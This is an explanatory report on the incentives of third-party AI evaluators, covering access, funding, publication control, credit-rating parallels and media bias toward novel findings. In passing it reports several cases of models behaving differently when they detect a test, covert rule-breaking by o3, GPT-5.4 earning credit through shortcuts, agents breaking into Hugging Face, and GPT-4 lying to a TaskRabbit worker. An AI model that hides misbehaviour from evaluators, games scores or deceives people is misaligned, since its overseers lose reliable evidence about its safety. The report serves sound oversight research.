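# Incentives of AI evaluation providers and coverage of known risks

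## What AI evaluators do and who uses their work

AI evaluation providers, or evaluators, are the organisations and researchers who test AI systems and report the results. Some work inside the companies that build the systems, known as developers. Others are third-party evaluators: nonprofits, commercial firms, university groups and government institutes that are neither the developer nor part of it. Their work has recently become more politically important. In September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

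Evaluators need money, access to unreleased models, a good reputation and an advantage over other evaluators, and each of these needs can influence which tests they focus on. There is little direct evidence of how strong this influence is, so much of the debate relies on theory and on the experience of older industries such as auditing.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI evaluation as empirical work to establish a system's capabilities, safety properties and risks. Testers usually give the system a set of questions or scenarios and study its responses.

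### Four kinds of evaluation

A capability test measures what a system can do when testers try hard to bring out its best performance. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, ran several on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026. One of them, World-Class Bio, consists of open questions on niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored 68%, about nine percentage points above its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Scores can depend heavily on how much text testers let a model process. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, in which performance rose by up to 59% when models could process 100 million tokens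 (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million. Performance had not levelled off at that point, so a capability score is often a lower bound on what a system can do.

A propensity test examines what a model tends to do, regardless of how capable it is. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a context where high scores might lead the developer to remove the tested skill or block the release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison samples, so the good behaviour may not carry over to settings that look less like a test. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should run propensity tests.

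A safeguard test checks the protections around a model, often through red teaming, in which testers try to make the system behave harmfully. SecureBio's BioTIER test mixes harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones.

Evaluators can review a developer's own evidence without running new tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company instead asked third parties to criticise its methods, changed some of them, and explained why it rejected other suggestions. The Frontier Model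 Forum, the developers' industry body, also counts re-running some of a developer's tests as this kind of review. It acknowledges that reviewing methods alone cannot catch errors in how a test was run.

Buck, a user of the forum LessWrong who is a member of the nonprofit Redwood Research, calls the first three activities "fact generation" and the last "evidence analysis". He suspects the two require such different skills that it is not obvious any organisation should do both.

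### From request to published report

SecureBio's work for OpenAI shows fairly clearly that the developer decides whether to invite evaluators. No law requires it to, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the practice as reliant on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

OpenAI has assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. It offers all of them payment or free use of its models, and neither depends on the result. SecureBio asks to be reimbursed for its costs in some engagements, declines payment in others, and discloses which.

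The developer also largely sets the schedule. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI flagship, but got four, NPR reported, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for their own working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

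OpenAI also chose which versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to give testers. It supplied several snapshots, switched off its filters for biological content, and provided a "railfree" variant that had not learned to refuse. This access was generous by the field's standards because it let testers see what the model could do if someone got past its protections.

OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's strongest performance, but SecureBio chose the methods, which were four sets of knowledge questions, three multi-step tasks, and free exploration by its own virologists and molecular biologists. SecureBio also interprets and writes up its own results. It then shows a draft to the developer, which can mark confidential business information for removal but, under SecureBio's rules, cannot have a result removed for being unfavourable.

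The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published give the developer more power. They require evaluators to submit any publication for written approval and treat work on unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Outsiders cannot tell how far its approval power would extend in a dispute, because developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out. Terms also differ between clients. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers and that SecureBio, in the lowest, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

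The developer alone decides whether to release a model. SecureBio ran its safeguard test on GPT-5.6 Sol after the limited release, so the developer could use the 66% refusal rate to guide later fixes but not the launch.

### Suppliers and users

Developers' own teams do the baseline testing, first for a model's dangerous capabilities and then of its protections. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside work can complement this testing but not replace it.

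The best-known nonprofit evaluator outside the AI companies is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes founded in 2022. It measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and it accepts free access to models but no payment for its risk assessments. Firms such as EquiStamp build custom tests. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership that places evaluators from the consultancy Accenture inside the company. Academics tend to publish tests that anyone can run, such as Stanford's HELM, which scores many models on the same set of tests.

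Governments also have evaluation institutes. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for the measurement of advanced AI, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. Public ownership does not determine who controls the testing. Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no documented case of it running a model itself. In the view of Adan and colleagues, independence requires freedom to choose methods and publish results, the means to run and repeat tests, and a lasting institution.

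The categories overlap in practice. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to develop a test: a government builds it, a government hires a contractor, a grant funds a third party, or a company makes its own. The European Commission hired a contractor, a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI that includes SecureBio and EquiStamp, to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio's three-year part of the work includes custom tests for threat scenarios that existing tests miss.

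*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps who uses evaluation results. Developers use them to adjust their training and release plans. For example, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, with improvements to OpenAI's systems. Customers choose products partly by the scores they see in public rankings and the news. Regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly, so they depend on scores, audits and incident reports. Funders move capital towards developers whose models score well, and journalists decide which findings the other groups hear about. The map underlies a computer simulation meant to generate hypotheses, so the strength of each link is an open question.

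### Why quality is hard to judge

Economists use the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Car repair is a common example, since a driver whose car now runs well still does not know whether it needed the new part. Dave and colleagues apply the term to benchmark scores, which are proxies for abilities that customers cannot check themselves. It fits commissioned safety testing at least as well, because when an evaluator reports no problem, the client cannot tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak. Severe harms may be rare or slow to appear, so clients seldom find out later that a test was weak.

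Flaws in a test can also go unnoticed. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gained credit on some tasks through shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. A reader who saw only the first figure could not have caught the error. Leaked answers and unsolvable tasks can also make scores misleading.

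Developers' reports on new models leave out a lot about how the models were tested. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked such reports against a list of disclosure criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. The criteria measure disclosure, so a poor result means that readers cannot tell whether the testing was good. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

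Without such detail, clients and the public have little to go on except the evaluator's name. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of a clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and on which subjects. When clients and the public can't see the quality of an evaluator's work, a good reputation is valuable, so evaluators have reason to care about whatever builds one.

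### Known risks, coverage and retests

A known risk is a harm or failure that published work or incident records describe, and for which a test exists or could exist. Coverage is the share of risks on a stated list that someone has tested in adequate depth on the current version of a system. If evaluators have tested seven of ten listed risks, but tested two of those only on last year's model and another with only a handful of prompts, coverage is four in ten.

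Measured coverage of known risks depends heavily on which risks are listed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. An evaluator could test exhaustively for biological misuse and still leave most of that list untested.

Some AI risks are known because a researcher has shown the failure in a model. On one SecureBio task, the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol reliably found an established trick for getting genetic sequences past a commercial screening program. A failure of this kind usually comes with a test that others can rerun. Other risks are known because people are already being harmed, for example by biased decisions or by sexual images they never consented to. Evidence of these harms reaches the public as complaints, news stories and incident records,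 and someone has to turn it into a test before an evaluator can measure anything. Much of the harm also arises outside the companies that develop the models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI says that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. The two kinds of risk overlap, since a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) can be both a laboratory finding and a tool in daily use.

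A retest repeats an established test on a new model or version. Evaluators retest because old results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it and as users change their habits. New versions gain abilities, as the nine-point rise on World-Class Bio illustrates. Old weaknesses can also return, so OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A change to the test itself can also require a retest. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new software, it evaluated models again to keep the scores comparable.

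### Capacity in 2026

Few people do this work. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts the figure at around 35 in 2026, with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes described the shortage as one of talent rather than money, and METR has since secured about $71 million in commitments. METR (2026) had been more positive about hiring in its June progress report, which mentions strong interest from candidates and several good hires. SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 from a low base, according to Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026).

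Time is even scarcer. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit evaluator, said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks, and that several teams had to share one connection to the model with a cap on its use. Costs are also rising. EquiStamp's chief executive said that a harder version of one hacking test would require his firm to buy secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. These are the accounts of evaluators, who have an interest in asking for more time and money, but the access dates SecureBio has published support what they say about time.

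Demand then jumped in the autumn. METR placed six researchers inside Anthropic, roughly one in six of its staff if it still had about 35. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their effort keeping up with the documents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16 and that Apollo Research committed six people for four months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that it was unsettled who would pay for a larger field.

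Evaluators have to choose what to work on, because time spent on a retest is not available for other work. UK AISI lists how to set priorities as one of the field's open questions. According to UK AISI's summary of its advice, the French institute INESIA recommends that an evaluator short of time and computing power first establish which results matter to a decision. In pre-release testing, the developer makes that decision, and it also sets the dates and supplies the model.

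## How the paying client shapes the test

A developer is an outside evaluator's client even when it doesn't pay, because the evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. The developer chooses the evaluator, sets the scope, and decides how much access and time the evaluator gets. It often pays, and it usually has some control over what the evaluator publishes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* adds that developers largely control the interpretation of the results that the public hears.

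Each of these powers can lower coverage without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose published work describes ten risks of a new model, and the developer invites outsiders to test three. Their work may be thorough and their published results true, but no outsider has tested the other seven.

### Choosing the evaluator

Most evaluators specialise, so a developer's choice of evaluator also determines which risks get tested. Brundage and colleagues describe the private part of the field as a small number of organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security firm Irregular, which often concentrate on particular risks. A developer that invites only SecureBio will learn a lot about biological risks and little about whether its chatbot encourages self-harm. A developer can therefore leave a risk untested even when it picks a strong evaluator.

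A developer's written commitments can leave it free to invite no outside testers. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It does not commit to having outsiders repeat its tests unless its internal Safety Advisory Group asks for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for replication by third parties. That score applies to written commitments, and OpenAI has gone further in practice by inviting outsiders to test many of its models.

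An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluator Humane Intelligence, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators have privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost". The clearest documented example followed a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

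### Setting the scope

Within a subject, the client can limit the questions the evaluator tries to answer. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment consists mainly of capability tests on the model itself. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and governance. A capability test may show that a model can hack, but not whether anyone at the company would notice it hacking.

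The agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026 show how specific a scope can be. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the assignments:

- Apollo Research asks whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR looks at alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and at monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
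- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, analyses them during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of these assignments deals with biased decisions or harm to vulnerable users, so even excellent work would leave those risks untested.

METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it wanted. In October it had published a proposal for working out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment would be "less expansive", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A narrow scope can be chosen in good faith, since a small team may do better work on one well-defined question, but it becomes a problem if readers mistake the assessment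 for a general one.

Reviews of a developer's own report restrict the scope less visibly. METR reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The developer presents its evidence and the evaluator criticises it. The evaluator can reject the developer's argument, but it is less likely to investigate a risk that the developer left out.

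### Granting access and time

Some tests require deep access to the model. In black-box testing, the evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads its responses. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect or alter the model's internal workings. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are becoming unreliable because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested.

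Apollo's main evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the o3 model. Researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts could not have run this experiment or known how much the model's suspicion had improved its behaviour.

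Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote down its suspicion in only 0.8%. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but Anthropic's measurements support its point.

When the developer grants access also affects which risks a test can find. Developers have often given evaluators only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) holds that tests of this version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and the danger then depends partly on the company's monitoring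 and procedures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they have difficulty judging whether internal safeguards are adequate.

Short visits reduce the depth of the work. OpenAI initially planned two days on site for the Hugging Face investigation, but the researchers ended up with six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

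An evaluator can avoid these limits by testing without the developer's help, but only on models that are already public. METR labels 19 of the 22 risk assessments on its list as partnerships and the other three as work without company involvement. Those three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, leading developers promised outside evaluators much deeper access. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

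Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, six days later. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also plans to do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic will use other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

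On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives METR employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's six embedded researchers have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

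OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are more restrictive. OpenAI selects the staff that Apollo's researchers can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots".

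Her objection matters for coverage because an evaluator with a list of approved documents can check the risks the developer already knows about and has written down, while someone who can talk freely to engineers might hear about others. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has also promised assessors model snapshots from training, source code and monitoring data, which is far more than most outside evaluators have had. thezvi thinks the programme is valuable, particularly as no one forced OpenAI to start it, but that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

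### Paying for the work

A developer that commissions an evaluation pays for it directly. A fee that stays the same whatever the result, like OpenAI's, removes the most obvious temptation. But an evaluator that depends on fees still wants the next contract, and it will tend to build expertise in whatever developers will pay for. Known risks that no client will pay to test may get little attention. The best experimental evidence that the source of payment matters comes from a study of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

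Anthropic seems to accept that direct payment is a problem. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company will fund Accenture's work itself because the work is urgent, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Philanthropic grants make an evaluator dependent on donors instead of client fees. If the main donors care most about catastrophic risks, evaluators will have more money for those than for everyday harms such as biased decisions. Grants can also end, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic funding as too unpredictable and too small to support a larger field.

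METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and, according to AFP, no funding from AI companies or their executives. It does accept free access to models, including tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It intends to fund its own part in Anthropic's embedded programme. This policy removes the fee, but METR still depends on AI companies for access, which no donor can buy for it. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

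*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. It links each evaluation cited in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166, and the same outside evaluators appear repeatedly in different developers' cards. Some of them receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the money, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

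The study identifies the evaluators and funders involved, but not whether funders influenced any test. It can include only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some financial ties. Developers also decide which evaluations to cite in a system card, so a test that a developer commissioned but left out would not appear. The number of evaluations gives little indication of their depth, since a week of testing and a long investigation could each count as one.

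### Evaluators with something else to sell

Some evaluators earn money from developers in other ways. Scale AI built its business on supplying developers with training data written or labelled by people, and since 2024 it has also ranked their models on its SEAL leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion, which meant that Scale was ranking models developed by its part-owner as well as by its customers.

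A company that sells both data and evaluations may not want to embarrass a large data customer. It may also prefer to test for weaknesses that its data can fix, and neglect risks for which it has nothing to sell. If its training data resembles its test questions, customers' models may score well without being much better in general. These are reasons for concern rather than measured effects, and a firm can reduce them by keeping its data and evaluation teams apart.

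Developers can also pay for the tests themselves. OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3's high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI said it had not trained on the problems, but outsiders had been judging the score without knowing who had paid for the test.

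Accenture has a different kind of conflict because it makes money by helping companies adopt AI. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help clients use Claude, Anthropic's model. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. One condition, which Accenture would struggle to meet, is that an evaluator have no "other significant commercial business" with the leading developers. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not an ordinary fee.

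### Controlling publication

A developer with the right to approve a report before publication can limit what the public learns, even when the testing was broad. It could remove an unfavourable result or delay the report until the model has changed. Even a small redaction can remove details that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. Evaluators who expect an argument over a finding may also decide to investigate something else.

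In September 2026 Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as recently as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would stretch an already small workforce further.

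The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic eventually stopped requiring its approval to publish, except for evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers, which includes SecureBio. Evaluators in the two higher tiers can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. These evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it hides, so readers at least know there is a dispute.

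Published accounts suggest that redactions have so far had modest effects. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR said the public version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar assurance, with exceptions noted in the text.

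Redactions removed more from METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. After analysing internal data over about 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. METR still reported its main finding, but outsiders have less information with which to check it. In all these cases, the public also has to trust the evaluator's judgement of what mattered.

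Developers can also influence the public record by promoting results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they do this through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards, and that they have used somewhat frightening capability results to their advantage. Such publicity can make a model look powerful, while a routine retest that finds nothing new gives a developer less to promote.

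### What credit ratings show about issuer-pays

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the organization being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Credit ratings are the best-studied example. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade how likely it is to repay, with AAA as the highest grade.

The agencies used to charge investors instead. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses this gap to compare the two systems on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or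 lower credit quality, where a conflict of interest would be strongest.

Issuers can also practice evaluator shopping, choosing the evaluator they expect to be most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into securities and sold them in slices of differing risk. A bank could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the ratings it chose to publish. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, unbiased, normally distributed errors and the bank publishes only the highest rating, that rating will exceed the truth by about 0.85 standard deviations of those errors on average.

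The evidence that shopping explains what went wrong is mixed. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks had shopped around. But in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang found that AAA slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from other debts, defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them AAA than when only one had. The researchers concluded that the agencies had catered to issuers by loosening their standards when a competitor was more lenient.

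An earlier study by Griffin and Tang, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), offers similar evidence. Across 916 CDOs, they found that a leading agency often made adjustments beyond its own model that allowed larger AAA slices. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

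AI developers also choose their evaluators and often pay them, and a few large clients dominate the market, as a few large banks did in mortgage securities. But developers have less to gain from a lenient evaluator than bond issuers did. A bond rating was a single grade on a familiar scale, and many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. AI evaluators rarely give an overall verdict, and a developer can usually release its model whatever they find. Specialised evaluators are also hard to substitute for each other, and some of the most prominent refuse fees.

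AI evaluations are harder to police than bond ratings. Investors eventually learned which bonds had defaulted, so economists could compare the ratings with the outcomes. Tests of whether a model would help to build a weapon seldom have such a record. The rating studies also give little direct evidence about risks that an evaluator never examined, because they measured inflated grades.

The comparison may become closer under Illinois' SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires large developers to retain a third party for an annual audit starting in 2028. A developer that selects and pays its own auditor would have an issuer-pays arrangement, and a growing number of audit firms would give it more choice.

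### Is voluntary access worth having?

Some people in the AI safety movement think that outside evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that a dangerous-capability test reduces risk only if someone has to act on the result, and that in practice developers have remained free to release their models. They also object that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when developers should have to show that it is safe. They think evaluators depend too much on developers to criticise them freely, since developers control access and many evaluators used to work for them. A respected evaluator's involvement may also reassure the public and reduce the pressure for binding rules.

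Evaluators themselves offer some support for these criticisms. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she wouldn't describe its work up to that point as meaningful oversight, partly because non-disclosure agreements left it without formal authority to raise an alarm. However, the claim that no relevant laws exist is out of date. Besides the Illinois law, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes outside evaluation.

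The strongest reply is that voluntary access may be the only access available for now. If METR had refused to work on developers' terms, it would have been limited to public models and could not have measured the acceleration at Anthropic. In October 2026 it also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents after attacking it for three weeks. Defenders also argue that legislators will find it easier to require outside evaluations if capable evaluators already exist.

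This is a good reason to do the work, but readers may still be falsely reassured if evaluators don't tell them what they could not test. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits on its scope and access. In October it proposed that all developers allow such disclosure, along with private interviews with staff, but developers can still decline. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

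## Why new and striking findings can pay better than routine checks

Even an evaluator that is independent of its clients needs people to notice its work. A new or alarming finding may do more for its reputation among journalists, journals, funders, job applicants and developers than a careful retest of a familiar risk. If so, evaluators could neglect known risks without any client asking them to.

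Incentives will lead AI evaluators to do fewer retests only if rewards favour novelty and evaluators shift their effort in response. Research in medicine and psychology gives good reason to think that rewards favour novelty, but the claim that AI evaluators respond by retesting less still rests mostly on theory.

### Press and social media

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the "new, crazy, scary thing" a model can do appeals to the media, company founders and social media, which puts pressure on evaluators to look for such things. These audiences care much less about how often a model misbehaves. A failure makes almost as good a headline if it occurs in 1% of trials as in 50%, so an evaluator gains little publicity from measuring the rate.

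The best measurements of what newspapers cover come from medicine. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) traced the coverage of 4,723 studies of links between risk factors and diseases. Newspapers reported 13.1% of the initial studies of a link but only 2.4% of the later studies of the same link. They reported none of the 174 initial studies that found no effect. They ran 234 articles on 35 initial findings that the combined evidence later failed to confirm, but only four articles covered a later null result and mentioned that it refuted an earlier claim.

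A retest that finds an AI model still resists an old jailbreak is a null result of this kind, and the press will probably ignore it. But when studies looked at a risk factor readers could change, such as smoking, newspapers covered 12.8% of initial studies and 9.7% of later ones. By analogy, a retest of how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers might hold the press's interest better than a retest of an obscure jailbreak.

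Some striking stories from AI research have spread in versions that go beyond the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have. Its best-known example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and lied to the worker about being blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

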